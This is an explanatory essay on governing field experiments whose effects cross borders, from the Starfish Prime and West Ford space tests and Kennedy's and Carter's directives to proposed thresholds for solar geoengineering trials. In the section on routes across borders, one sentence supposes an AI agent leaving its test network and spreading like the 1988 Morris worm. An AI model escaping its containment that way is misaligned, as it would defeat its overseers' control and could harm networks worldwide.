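# The governance of field experiments with planetary effects

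## Experiments whose effects cross borders: the basic ideas

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test named Starfish Prime. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin 1976), a review for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, notes that the yield, altitude and time were public beforehand. The decision to fire was American, but the explosion left an unexpected belt of radiation around the whole Earth. The belt damaged satellites, including a joint American and British one.

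Starfish Prime was a field experiment, meaning a deliberate test in the open world, outside a laboratory or other containment. Most field experiments affect only the people who live nearby. A few affect people in many countries who had no say in the decision, or could do so only if they went wrong. Ordinary research rules do not solve the governance problem these few raise. Accidents and routine pollution are not deliberate tests, so they are excluded here, even though a power station may put far more material into the air than any experiment does.

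An early official definition, in President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963), used different criteria. The memorandum, issued nine months after Starfish Prime, covered large-scale experiments that might have "significant or protracted effects on the physical or biological environment". It also covered experiments that could lead to allegations of such effects, even if the sponsor (the agency, university, company or person that runs the experiment) was sure the allegations would prove unfounded. It would not have covered a computer program that spread through the world's networks, since such a program has no obvious effect on the physical or biological environment.

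### Three routes to a global effect

The oldest route across borders is dispersal, in which gas, particles, radiation or orbiting objects travel away from where they were released. The Starfish warhead carried material that the explosion turned into a radioactive tracer, cadmium-109, so that scientists could follow the debris. Hoerlin reports that Soviet researchers collected this cadmium on the ground in Moscow, Tbilisi, Vladivostok and Arkhangelsk between 1964 and 1967. Dispersal can carry a substance everywhere, but it doesn't increase the amount. The sponsor knows roughly how much it released, and the radioactivity of cadmium-109 halves every 470 days.

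Organisms reproduce, so the amount released is a poor guide to the eventual effect. In 1995 Australian government scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. It reached the mainland that October and spread through wild rabbits across much of the country. Two years later, farmers in New Zealand released the virus there illegally after their government had refused to let it in. A gene drive, a genetic element that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit, would be designed to spread in this way.

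Software spreads across borders by being copied. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine over the early internet. He meant it to spread without disturbing anyone, but he underestimated how often it would infect the same computer again, and it overloaded thousands of them. A copied program does not become diluted with distance, and it needs no host animal or breeding season. An AI agent that left its test network could spread in the same way.

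How an experiment's effects cross borders determines what a regulator can usefully measure. A limit in kilograms makes sense for an inert gas or a mineral dust, but it means very little for a virus and nothing for a computer program.

### Harm now, catastrophic failure and later use

People debating these experiments often treat three questions as one: whether the trial itself does harm, whether it could fail catastrophically, and whether it prepares for later large-scale use that would do harm. Someone who honestly answers one question can therefore seem to be evading another. The answers can differ greatly for solar geoengineering, the set of proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight.

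The evidence on present harm is fairly reassuring. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) gives the example of a release of about one kilogram of aerosols, far less than an aircraft emits on a flight. A trial in Alameda, California, sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, and independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. Talati is not neutral, since she has sat on oversight committees for two such research efforts and favours research under supervision, but the quantities are small by any estimate.

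Catastrophic failure is a separate issue because it depends on what happens if the experts are wrong. In May 1962 Kennedy joked to reporters about the coming high-altitude nuclear test: "Van Allen says it is not going to affect the belt." National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* reports that James Van Allen, who had discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts, was wrong. Early predictions of how long the test's new radiation belt would last still ranged from some months to a few years, and the longer ones were more realistic, according to *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015).

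A sponsor can sometimes estimate the most harm an experiment could do without a good forecast of its effects. Before two high-altitude tests in 1958, American scientists discussed whether ultraviolet light from the explosions would burn a hole in the ozone layer. Hoerlin, who took part, calls the discussions inconclusive. But the scientists also argued that even destroying all the ozone within 50 km would remove only a minute share of the world's supply (about two parts in 100,000, by area), and that winds would soon close the gap. That argument holds even if the chemistry is wrong, as long as the damage stays within the assumed radius. Similar reasoning works for a kilogram of mineral dust, but there may be no such radius to assume for an organism that breeds.

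Much of the opposition to solar geoengineering trials concerns later use. *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, an overview from the information service SRM360, reports that some governance experts think opponents react less to the environmental impact than to the "symbolic act of going outside". They fear that the technology will weaken efforts to cut emissions, or that one country will deploy it alone. These objections apply however small the release is. In 2012 a British project named SPICE planned to spray only water, from a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon. Campaigners opposed it, but according to SRM360 the project ended because two of the researchers were found to hold a patent related to the technology. Both the opposition and the concern about the patent were about later use, since the water would have harmed nobody and a patent matters only if someone intends to use the invention.

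Under American rules on human research, review boards should not weigh the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The US health department's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP) defends this boundary in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Its test is causal proximity, meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. By this test, a harm that depends on a chain of later decisions is too speculative for a review board to consider. Another argument for the boundary is that a trial may show that a method does not work, and so prevent a bad deployment. Test mining of the deep seabed is done partly for this reason, because companies and governments want to know what full-scale mining would do to life on the bottom.

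Reviewing a trial without considering later use assumes that somebody else will decide about that use carefully. Talati finds no international body able and willing to govern even research on solar geoengineering. If reviewers set later use aside, perhaps nobody will consider it until patents, investors and trained staff have made it much easier to go ahead than to stop. Supporters and opponents of small trials disagree mainly about how likely this is, which is a matter of judgement.

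### Why consent, national law and compensation fall short

Research ethics rests on individual consent. The 1979 *Belmont Report*, the founding statement of American research ethics, says that in most cases people should enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. But the rules built on this principle protect "human subjects", defined in the wording quoted in the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* as living individuals about whom an investigator obtains data. Someone who breathes the air downwind of an experiment is not a subject if nobody collects data about them. SACHRP, a US federal advisory committee on human research protections, observes that nobody recruits such people or asks for their consent, and that the criteria for approving a study mention only risks to subjects.

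SACHRP wants boards to protect these bystanders too, where the risk is more than minimal and follows directly from the research. Its examples are sexual partners, family members, and visitors to a dormitory where recycled wastewater is being tested. An investigator could at least foresee that such people would be affected, and could often warn them. Individual consent is not workable for the whole population of the Earth. If everyone had to agree, a single refusal would stop any experiment, however useful. If the experiment went ahead despite refusals, those who refused could not withdraw, because they cannot leave the atmosphere. Trivial exposures need no consent, and SACHRP would have boards ignore the ordinary risks of daily life. Where the risk is serious, some collective decision has to replace individual consent.

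Each government makes collective decisions only for its own territory. The state of origin, the country under whose jurisdiction or control an experiment takes place, can allow or forbid it. The countries that would suffer transboundary harm (harm caused by an activity in another country) can do neither, and their citizens do not vote in the state of origin. Sponsors can also move an experiment to another country. Harvard researchers planned for years to release up to a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon in the stratosphere, in a project called SCoPEx. Talati writes that after a preliminary equipment test in Sweden did not go ahead in 2021, the researchers considered a site in the United States before they gave up the project in 2024.

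The global commons are areas outside any country's jurisdiction, such as the high seas and outer space, so there is no territorial government to ask for permission to experiment there. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to protect the marine environment wherever they act. By 2005, scientists were seeding patches of ocean of up to 100 square kilometres with iron and sending out sound signals that receivers could pick up 18,000 km away. Yet Verlaan (2005), in *The marine scientific research and marine environmental protection provisions of UNCLOS*, found no consistent, internationally agreed way to review such projects in advance.

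Compensating people after an experiment has harmed them works best when the victims are few and known. From 1975 the US government paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren of men in the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had studied syphilis. These relatives had not been subjects themselves, but had probably caught the disease from the men who were. The government could pay them because the infection had passed through identifiable people.

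It is difficult to prove that a planetary experiment caused a particular effect. After Starfish Prime, the Telstar satellite measured many electrons at high altitudes, and researchers argued over whether the bomb had put them there, since nobody had measured that region before the test. Hoerlin considered the question not fully resolved 14 years later. Anyone claiming damages would face the same lack of earlier measurements. Money also cannot bring back an extinct species or retrieve an organism that has established itself in the wild.

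A sponsor also cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose an experiment has a probability *p* of causing harm worth *H*, and the sponsor owns assets worth *A*. The expected loss to the world is *p* × *H*, but the sponsor's own expected loss is only *p* × min(*H*, *A*). Talati reports that Stardust Solutions, a start-up developing particles for solar geoengineering, has raised $60 million. A company that had $60 million and risked causing $6 billion of harm (an illustrative figure, not an estimate for Stardust) would bear one per cent of the possible loss, and so would have far too little reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance or a government guarantee can narrow the gap, but only if somebody requires it before the experiment begins.

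### Notification, assessment and licensing

Rules that apply before an experiment have three parts, including notification and consultation. Notification means telling an authority, another state or the public about the experiment. It gives others time to protect themselves, prepare measurements or object, but does not by itself give anyone a veto. In May 1962 the British radio astronomer Bernard Lovell, who knew of the plan for Starfish Prime, begged the Americans in a public lecture to carry out such projects only by international agreement, but the test went ahead in July. Consultation is more demanding because the sponsor must discuss the experiment with those who may be affected before the decision is made.

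Assessment is the study of an experiment's likely effects before anyone approves it. In environmental law it takes the form of an environmental impact assessment (EIA). Assessment can improve an experiment considerably. During the American tests of 1958, staff on Johnston Island found seabirds sitting helpless on the docks after the Teak explosion. They expected two to three times as much heat from the next explosion, Orange, so they laid a smoke screen over the neighbouring bird refuge. They changed how they ran the test because of this forecast, without reconsidering whether to run it.

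An assessment can also be only as reliable as the science behind it. The year before Teak, weapons scientists at Livermore reported that they could not agree on a reliable model of the heat that would reach the ground directly below the explosion. Verlaan similarly questions how useful impact assessments are in practice for an ocean that researchers still know poorly. She proposes making research into an experiment's own effects a condition of permission.

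That requires a licence, or permit, which is an official approval without which the experiment is unlawful. Of the three parts, only licensing can stop a sponsor, and a licence can also carry conditions. A funder can impose similar conditions by contract. The British research agency ARIA requires that the outdoor solar geoengineering trials it funds release nothing toxic and that their effects disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. But ARIA oversees only the work it funds, and Stardust does not need its money. A national licence has the same weakness on a larger scale, since it binds only those whom the licensing state can reach. The licensing authority also needs a sound assessment of the experiment as a basis for its decision.

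Kennedy's memorandum set out all three parts on a single page. Agencies had to give notice early enough for the government to modify, postpone or cancel an experiment. They had to submit a detailed evaluation of its importance and possible effects, and they needed the President's approval before conducting any experiment that might have significant or protracted adverse effects. This process took place entirely within the U.S. government, which kept the final decision even on experiments that might do harm beyond the United States. For those, the memorandum said only that international scientific bodies or intergovernmental organizations "may be consulted", where appropriate.

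## The first rules: nuclear tests and copper needles in space

In the five years before Kennedy issued his memorandum, the American armed forces and weapons laboratories ran experiments in space that damaged satellites and alarmed astronomers in several countries. Scientists reviewed some of these experiments beforehand, but no standing procedure required a review.

### Argus and Starfish Prime

In October 1957 the physicist Nicholas Christofilos suggested that a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would leave electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Military strategists hoped that a dense cloud of electrons would defend against Soviet missiles by destroying the electronics of warheads flying through it (Barentine 2025, *‘Setting Fire to the Last Forest’*). To test the idea, the Defense Department launched three nuclear weapons from a ship in the South Atlantic in 1958, in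 an operation named Argus. The weapons had yields of one to two kilotons and exploded at altitudes of about 200, 240 and 540 km. According to Hoerlin, the first went off only four months after the decision to proceed.

Each explosion produced a shell of trapped electrons around the Earth, 90 to 150 km thick, which lasted several weeks, too short a time to be much use against missiles. The Defense Department kept the operation secret and released the results a year later. Hoerlin knew of no complaints about environmental harm from Argus, while Barentine reports that scientists protested. Both can be right, because the protests were about secrecy. Many researchers had not known, in the weeks after the tests, that the upper atmosphere contained so many extra electrons.

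Starfish Prime, the 1.4-megaton explosion of July 1962, was roughly a thousand times as powerful as an Argus shot. Its radiation belt was between 1,000 and 10,000 times as intense as the Argus belts, judging by Hoerlin's comparisons with Argus and with three Soviet tests later that year. Only about five per cent of the electrons from the radioactive debris became trapped, but a tenth of those were still trapped a year later.

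The satellites failed gradually, as the electrons wore out their solar cells. Ariel, the joint British and American satellite, worked only intermittently from the fourth day. Transit 4B stopped transmitting on 2 August, and Traac, a research satellite, followed about five weeks after the explosion. In 1976 Hoerlin counted three damaged satellites, but a 2010 report by a US defence agency, cited by Barentine, found at least eight. The explosion also produced an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy, far stronger than forecast. On the Hawaiian island of Oahu, about 1,400 km away, the pulse briefly put out a street lighting system and disabled parts of some electronic equipment.

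Nobody was in orbit that day, but Hoerlin later calculated the radiation dose an astronaut would have received a week after the test at 435 km, the altitude of the Skylab space station of the 1970s. Behind thin shielding, the dose could have reached 50 rads in a single 90-minute orbit. NASA's recommended limit for the eyes was 27 rads in a year. Doubling the shielding would have cut the dose to about five rads.

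James Webb, the head of NASA, took his concerns to Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and reportedly to Kennedy himself. He wanted future nuclear experiments limited to lower altitudes, and the government cancelled Uracca, a small explosion that Los Alamos had proposed for 1,300 km. Hoerlin, who worked at Los Alamos, thought the decision was emotional, since Uracca would have added less than one per cent to the artificial belts. But Webb had objected only after Starfish Prime had done its damage, and he succeeded because he had access to the President's adviser, which a foreign satellite operator did not have.

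### Copper needles in orbit

Long-distance radio at that time relied partly on the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere that bends signals back to the ground. High-altitude nuclear explosions could disrupt this layer for hours or days. The US Air Force therefore paid for Project West Ford, which aimed to put an artificial reflector into orbit. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory planned to release about 75 pounds (34 kg) of copper wire per attempt, cut into hundreds of millions of needles thinner than a human hair. Each needle was a dipole, a simple antenna, and was 1.8 cm long, half the wavelength of the radio signals. At an altitude of about 3,600 km, the needles would spread along their orbit until they formed a belt around the Earth.

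Astronomers feared that the belt would scatter sunlight into their telescopes and radio signals into their receivers. Nobody knew whether spacecraft would be safe inside it. The needles' lifetime in orbit was also uncertain, so the engineers chose an orbit in which the pressure of sunlight would push them back into the atmosphere within about seven years.

The first launch, in October 1961, failed. The needles were embedded in naphthalene, the substance in mothballs, which was supposed to evaporate in sunlight and release them. But the dispenser did not spin properly, and the needles stayed in clumps. On the second attempt, in May 1963, between 15 and 40 per cent of the 480 million needles came free, which was enough to relay signals. By mid-June they had formed a complete belt around the Earth, with three to nine needles per cubic kilometre.

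Two British scientists, Donald Blackwell and Robert Wilson, had predicted that a successful belt would brighten the night sky behind it by about two per cent. In the last firm sighting, nine days after launch, the Palomar Observatory in California measured the belt's brightness at 1.6 per cent of the sky's. By the end of May it was at most half that. A search with a radio telescope detected nothing. Most of the loose needles fell back to Earth around the beginning of 1966, as Lincoln Laboratory had calculated.

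The forecasts were therefore good for a belt that formed roughly as planned, but less useful to astronomers for understanding a malfunction. In 2001, researchers estimated that about 750,000 needles from the failed first launch had still been in orbit in 1999, although together they weighed only about 60 grams.

### How scientists reviewed West Ford

The Space Science Board, a National Academy of Sciences body that advised the US government on space research, had begun to study the project in 1959. It appointed a committee under Oswald Villard, an electrical engineer at Stanford. In April 1960 the committee told the Board in confidence that it was "deeply disturbed" and recommended that the Air Force end the project. Its members worried about the first belt. They also worried that if it succeeded, the United States and the Soviet Union might each put up larger belts, which could make radio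 astronomy from the ground impossible at some wavelengths.

Less than eight weeks later the committee supported the project. Members had studied the behaviour of the needles further, but Barentine attributes the change mainly to Lloyd Berkner, the chairman of the Board, who pressed individual members to drop their opposition. Berkner thought that the Air Force would launch the needles regardless of what the scientists said, and that the scientists would have more influence if they cooperated.

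He had a point. The Air Force changed its plans for the rocket in 1961, and the new plans would have put the needles into an orbit where they might have stayed for more than 20 years. A second committee of the Board, under the radio astronomer John Findlay, urged the Air Force to wait for a rocket that could reach the intended orbit, and the Air Force waited. This was probably the most useful thing any of the reviewers did, and it would have been harder to do from outside. However, a committee is poorly placed to judge whether a project should go ahead if its chairman has already decided that it will.

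In June 1960 the Board published a statement that it expected the first test to harm no branch of science, but was "very much concerned" about the harm an operational system might do. Findlay recalled that astronomers disagreed about tactics. Some wanted to oppose even a harmless test, because a successful one would make the military want more, but a majority chose to let the test go ahead and measure its effects. Opponents and supporters of small solar geoengineering trials now disagree on much the same point.

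The White House adopted the Board's distinction as policy in August 1961. It promised to plan no more launches until scientists, including foreign ones, had evaluated the first experiment, and it made any later launch depend on safeguards against interference with science. The promise was open to interpretation. In April 1962, a month after American diplomats had told a United Nations committee that no additional belts were under consideration, the Air Force released six larger dipoles to study how quickly their orbits would decay. These were too few to form a belt, and radar could track each of them. The promise was not tested after 1963, because active communications satellites had by then made such belts obsolete.

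Outside experts also had trouble checking the forecasts. In April 1961, the Harvard astronomer William Liller published an assessment of the needles' effects on optical astronomy. The astronomical analysis was his own, but his most important inputs, the density of the needles and how fast they would disperse, came from the project's sponsor, Lincoln Laboratory. He warned that he could not verify these figures because the details of the orbit and the dispenser were classified. The figures turned out to be sound, but astronomers could establish this only after the launch.

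The Board tried to inform astronomers by sending reprints of Liller's article and three others to 1,100 members of the International Astronomical Union, 800 of them outside the United States. Even so, some astronomers at the Union's assembly that August appeared to be hearing of the project for the first time. The Union declared that nobody had the right to alter the Earth's surroundings significantly until other countries had studied the plan and agreed to it. It also asked governments not to launch until they had shown beyond doubt that doing so would not harm astronomy.

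Edward Purcell, a Harvard physicist who sat on a presidential panel that had reviewed West Ford, thought this standard was impossible to meet. He argued that if no weighing of risks could ever justify an irreversible action, only responsible people would be stopped from acting. According to an editorial in *Science*, probably nobody would have detected the belt if the Americans had kept the project secret, and the sponsor could have avoided the two years of controversy that announcing it had caused.

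These are good arguments for openness and for comparing risks with benefits, but they do not explain why one government should make the comparison for everybody. Bernard Lovell, the British astronomer who had also objected to Starfish Prime, said after the 1963 launch that the attitude that allowed the experiment "without international agreement and safeguards" was more damaging than the experiment itself.

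### Kennedy's memorandum, clause by clause

Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum No. 235, *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects*, on 17 April 1963, three weeks before the second West Ford launch. He sent the confidential memorandum to eleven officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the director of the National Science Foundation. He mentioned no earlier experiment in it, so the connection with Starfish Prime and West Ford is an inference, but most of its provisions address a problem that one or the other had raised.

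The most original rule in the opening paragraph brought an experiment under the procedure simply because it might prompt allegations, at home or abroad. West Ford fits this description closely. If the rule had covered only experiments likely to do harm, Lincoln Laboratory could have avoided review by relying on its own forecast that the needles were harmless. Under the rule on allegations, the sponsor no longer made that preliminary decision. The rule could also cover harmless experiments that sounded alarming, but inclusion led to a review rather than a ban.

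The early notice required by clause 1 went to the President's science adviser. The ground for changing or stopping an experiment was "the national interest", so harm to foreigners counted only as much as American officials decided.

Under clause 2 the sponsor wrote the evaluation, so the first assessment came from the people who wanted the experiment, as in West Ford. But clause 3 required the science adviser to make sure that the need for the experiment had been properly weighed against its possible adverse effects, and clause 4 allowed the adviser to demand more studies or commission an independent one before making a recommendation to the President. An adviser inside the government could also obtain classified data that Liller had been unable to see.

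Clause 5 sets a narrower condition for presidential approval than the one for notification. The notification condition omits the word "adverse" and includes experiments that might only attract allegations. A sponsor could therefore have to report an experiment that did not strictly need the President's approval. The difference may have mattered little in practice, since clause 4 sent the adviser's recommendation to the President in either case.

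Clause 6 set a separate procedure for experiments with major implications for national security, and gave atmospheric nuclear tests as the example. The sponsor had to notify both the national security adviser and the science adviser, and send them its evaluation. The national security adviser then decided, case by case, how to review the experiment. A second Starfish Prime would have followed this procedure. The experiments most likely to damage other countries' satellites therefore had the least predictable review, under an official whose main responsibility was not the environment.

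Clause 7 required agencies to explain these experiments to the public early and widely, but only after approval and only as far as national security allowed. People outside the government therefore could not use this information to influence the decision. Lincoln Laboratory had been more open about West Ford, presenting the project's basic parameters to scientists by October 1960, a year before the first launch. The public announcement of the second launch, in 1963, came only three days beforehand.

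Clause 8 provided for an optional consultation about effects beyond the United States, which could include the National Academy of Sciences and international bodies. The science adviser recommended whether to hold it after discussing the matter with the State Department and the experiment's sponsor. Foreigners therefore had no say in whether they would be consulted, although the sponsor did.

The memorandum set out a complete approval procedure, from notice through evaluation and review to a decision, but it had large gaps. Kennedy did not define "large-scale", set no deadlines or penalties, and addressed only federal agencies. The memorandum also did not provide for monitoring an experiment afterwards, although the government had promised this for West Ford.

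Nuclear tests soon came under a much simpler rule. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained lawful as long as they did not spread radioactive debris outside the testing country's territory. The Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026), a report on nuclear weapons and power sources in orbit, lists the damage from weapons tests among the reasons the two superpowers accepted new restrictions.

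A ban on one class of experiment can be applied without forecasting effects or judging a sponsor's motives. It works best when the forbidden activity is easy to define and detect, as a nuclear explosion in the open air is, and when governments do not expect to need that activity again. A treaty ban binds only the countries that join. France and China did not join the test ban treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

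### International review and the duty to consult

Scientists already had an international body that could review space experiments, the Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), part of the international federation of scientific unions, had set it up in 1961. Much of the group's early work concerned the risk that spacecraft would carry life from Earth to other planets. In 1964 it recommended that countries send only fly-by missions to Mars for the time being. A panel it had convened proposed that any spacecraft meant to land should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism.

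To show why one organism mattered, the panel calculated that a microbe dividing once every 30 days, with no deaths, would have about as many descendants in eight years as there are bacteria on Earth. The panel chose its limit to keep the risk small over a decade of landings while still allowing exploration. The reverse problem, that samples from Mars might contaminate the Earth, is a modern example of a very small chance of a global disaster.

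COSPAR's standards had scientific authority but no legal force. A subcommittee of the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space suggested that states ask the group to analyse risky experiments "where Member States consider it appropriate", according to Tennen's legal history, *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*. A government could therefore avoid an unwelcome opinion by deciding that an analysis was not appropriate. COSPAR relaxed its rules over the following decades and by 1984 had dropped its overall limits on the probability of contamination.

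The Soviet Union wanted a much stronger rule for experiments in space. In March 1962 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that countries should discuss and agree in advance on any experiment that might hinder others in exploring space. A Soviet draft declaration that year would have permitted such experiments only after agreement between "the countries concerned", which would have given each of them a veto. The United States held, in a paper prepared for the United Nations committee in March 1962, that neither consulting other countries nor obtaining their approval could be a precondition for American activities in space.

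The compromise, a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1963, required prior discussion but gave no state a veto. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty made this principle binding law when the treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967. If a state has reason to believe that an "activity or experiment" that it or its nationals plan would cause potentially harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities in space, it must undertake appropriate international consultations before going ahead. A state that fears interference from somebody else's plan may request consultation. Barentine traces the article to the astronomers' campaign against West Ford, and Tennen traces it to the Soviet proposals. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since the United Nations committee had West Ford on its agenda in the same month that Khrushchev wrote his letter.

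Article IX goes further than Kennedy's memorandum because it makes consultation a duty and, through the word "nationals", covers private companies. But its condition for consultation is weaker in one respect, because the planning state decides whether it has reason to expect interference, whereas under the memorandum a foreign allegation could be enough. The treaty also does not specify who must take part, how long consultations should last or what happens if they fail.

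The duty also protects a narrow set of interests. A country can invoke the consultation clause if its satellites are at risk, but has no clear claim if the risk is to its farmers or fisheries. In 1963, Canadian diplomats pointed out that the declaration did not specifically require consultation about experiments that would harm the Earth's natural environment, but they were confident that any state planning one would consult "spontaneously". Even the astronomers' claim is uncertain, because it depends on whether observing from the ground counts as exploring or using outer space. The space policy scholars Michael Byers and Aaron Boley, whom Barentine quotes, argue that the history of West Ford confirms that it does.

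No state is publicly known to have formally invoked the consultation clause. China, for example, did not consult other countries before it destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in January 2007, creating thousands of pieces of debris. Governments may have settled other cases in informal talks that neither side described as Article IX consultations. The wording also gives a sponsor little reason to start consultations, because doing so in effect concedes that its experiment could cause harmful interference.

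### The 1977 directive and what remains of it

President Carter issued a new directive, PD/NSC-25, on 14 December 1977. *Presidential Directives (PD)*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the directive's subject as "Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Large-scale Adverse Environmental Effects" and the launch of nuclear systems into space. Carter's title applied "large-scale" to the effects, whereas Kennedy's had applied it to the experiment. The newer wording better describes a small release that could have very large consequences, such as the release of an organism that breeds.

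The half of the directive on nuclear launches was better known. Spacecraft sometimes carry radioactive material for heat or electricity, and a launch accident could scatter it. The American Institute of Physics reports that the 1977 policy effectively required the President to approve every such launch, and that the White House science office controlled access to the final decision.

President Trump replaced that part in August 2019 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 20 (NSPM-20), *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (White House, 2019). It sorts launches by risk and lets agency heads approve most government launches themselves. A government launch needs White House approval if the chance of an accident exposing any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation is one in a million or higher, or if it carries a reactor that uses anything other than low-enriched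 uranium. For civilian agencies, the director of the White House science office can give this approval without referring the decision to the President. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches at every level of risk.

NSPM-20 changed only the ninth numbered paragraph of Carter's directive, substituting a sentence that refers nuclear launches to the new procedure. The provisions on large-scale experiments were therefore still in force after August 2019. No later published order is known to have cancelled them, but their status in 2026 is a little less certain because presidents do not publish every security directive. One of Carter's own, from 1979, still appears on the federation's list only as "Sensitive Title". A federal agency planning an experiment with possible large-scale environmental effects probably must still follow the 1977 procedure. Like Kennedy's memorandum,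 the directive is an instruction from a president to his own government, so it would not cover a private company spending its own money.

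## Which experiments need approval

Kennedy's memorandum did not define "large-scale", so officials had to judge each case themselves. A threshold, the point at which a duty begins to apply, lets sponsors know in advance whether they need approval. Regulators can base it on the quantity released, the physical effect, the area and duration, the purpose, the technique or the degree of public concern. Their choice determines which harmless tests need permission and which risky ones do not. The debate is most advanced for solar geoengineering, for which several groups have proposed numerical thresholds.

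### What each kind of threshold catches and misses

A limit on quantity is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can weigh the material before it is released. Rules for large AI models similarly use thresholds based on the number of computing operations. But a kilogram of one substance may have a larger effect than a tonne of another. The researchers in Alameda planned to spray less than 100 tons of sea salt a year, according to Talati. The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) proposed a limit of one tonne per experiment, which could have stopped them even though the sea naturally releases salt into the air.

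The same limit would not apply to Make Sunsets, an American start-up that launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to the public. According to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the company told the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2025 that it had released about 0.1 tons in all. Its launches have little scientific value. After it launched balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering.

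The usual measure of physical effect is radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). The same unit can describe the effects of salt, sulphur and chalk. However, somebody must predict the forcing before the test, and researchers may be running a cloud test because they cannot predict it. The Academies' committee found large uncertainty about where, and by how much, added particles brighten clouds over the sea. A forcing limit would also miss a particle that reflected little sunlight but destroyed ozone. A strict limit that applied to everybody could cover cargo ships, whose exhaust can brighten clouds over 2,500 km² for six hours.

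Limits on area and duration are meant to keep a test local and short. Australian researchers have been spraying salt water from a barge to brighten the clouds over the Great Barrier Reef and cool the corals below. They regard this work as local adaptation, and an area limit might exempt it, but a much larger fleet of sprayers could cool the whole planet. A time limit, by contrast, can be too strict. The physicist David Keith has suggested particles that would levitate in the stratosphere and stay there far longer than ordinary ones. Testing a tiny amount of them would break a rule such as ARIA's 24-hour limit, even if their effect on the climate were too small to measure.

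Purpose is harder to establish than weight or area. Between 2008 and 2010, a Russian team released particles in the lower atmosphere and said it was studying the effects of aerosols in the stratosphere. SRM360 sees little resemblance between the two, but a rule based on declared purpose would still cover the tests. The same rule would miss E-PEACE, a 2011 experiment on how particles affect clouds over the eastern Pacific. Its results were useful for cloud brightening, but the researchers had not labelled their work as geoengineering.

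Legislators often restrict experiments by technique. More than 30 American states have considered bills to ban solar geoengineering, and SRM360 finds that the wording often groups it with cloud seeding, which people have used since the 1940s to change local rain and snowfall. A ban on reflecting sunlight would also not cover thinning certain clouds, which would cool the Earth by letting more heat escape. Researchers in the Alps have run experiments relevant to this method since 2021.

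Kennedy's rule on allegations made public concern a reason for review. The Oxford Martin School's *Why you need to get involved in the geoengineering debate* also treats public concern as central, and says experimenters routinely answer it by pointing to the small scale of their tests. Such a rule can require review of tests that release nothing. One British team plans to carry mineral dust into the stratosphere in a box and bring all of it back, but the *Daily Mail* reported the programme the team belongs to as a plan to dim the sun. The rule also rewards secrecy, since people cannot object to what they have not heard of. Talati notes that Stardust, which has disclosed nothing about its outdoor work, attracted little public attention until recently.

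### The allowed zone and the two thresholds

In *Cooling the Earth Through Solar Radiation Management* (2010), Morgan and Ricke of Carnegie Mellon University proposed an "allowed zone" that combined three measures: the change in average global forcing, how long that change lasts, and the change in the rate of ozone destruction. Scientists could run any experiment inside the zone without formal international approval, provided they announced it beforehand and published all the results. National rules would still apply. The further an experiment went outside the zone, the more international vetting it would need.

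Morgan and Ricke gave no numerical limits for the zone. They wanted researchers to work out the limits and a body such as the network of national science academies to vet them. They also suggested extending the zone to longer durations for tiny amounts of long-lived particles such as Keith's. Three years later, in *Needed*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Morgan, Nordhaus and Gottlieb proposed a stricter approach, a voluntary code under which nobody would do field research outside the zone until a national and international system of governance existed.

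The numbers came in the same year from Keith and Edward Parson, a professor of law. Keith was developing a stratospheric experiment himself, which he disclosed. Parson and Keith (2013), in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, suggested two thresholds, both averaged over the whole Earth and a whole year:

- Below about 10⁻⁶ W/m² (a millionth of a watt per square metre), research could proceed. Sponsors would have to enter their plans in a public register in advance, disclose the results, and follow environmental and safety rules consistent enough between countries to deter them from shopping for a lax one.
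- Above about 10⁻² W/m² (a hundredth of a watt), there would be a moratorium. Scientists would promise not to conduct such experiments, and governments would promise not to conduct, fund or allow them.

They proposed no rule for the range in between, which spans a factor of 10,000. They expected few proposals there because they saw little scientific reason for tests of that size.

The averaging makes a large difference to what these thresholds permit. If an experiment changes the local energy balance by *f* over an area *a* for a time *t*, the average forcing is

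*f* × (*a* / area of the Earth) × (*t* / one year).

A test that dims sunlight by 10 W/m² would reach the lower threshold if it covered about 19,000 km², nearly the area of Wales, for one day. It would reach the upper threshold if it covered about 510,000 km², roughly the area of Spain, for a year. The lower threshold therefore protects the global climate very well, but people underneath a test that stays below it might still notice effects.

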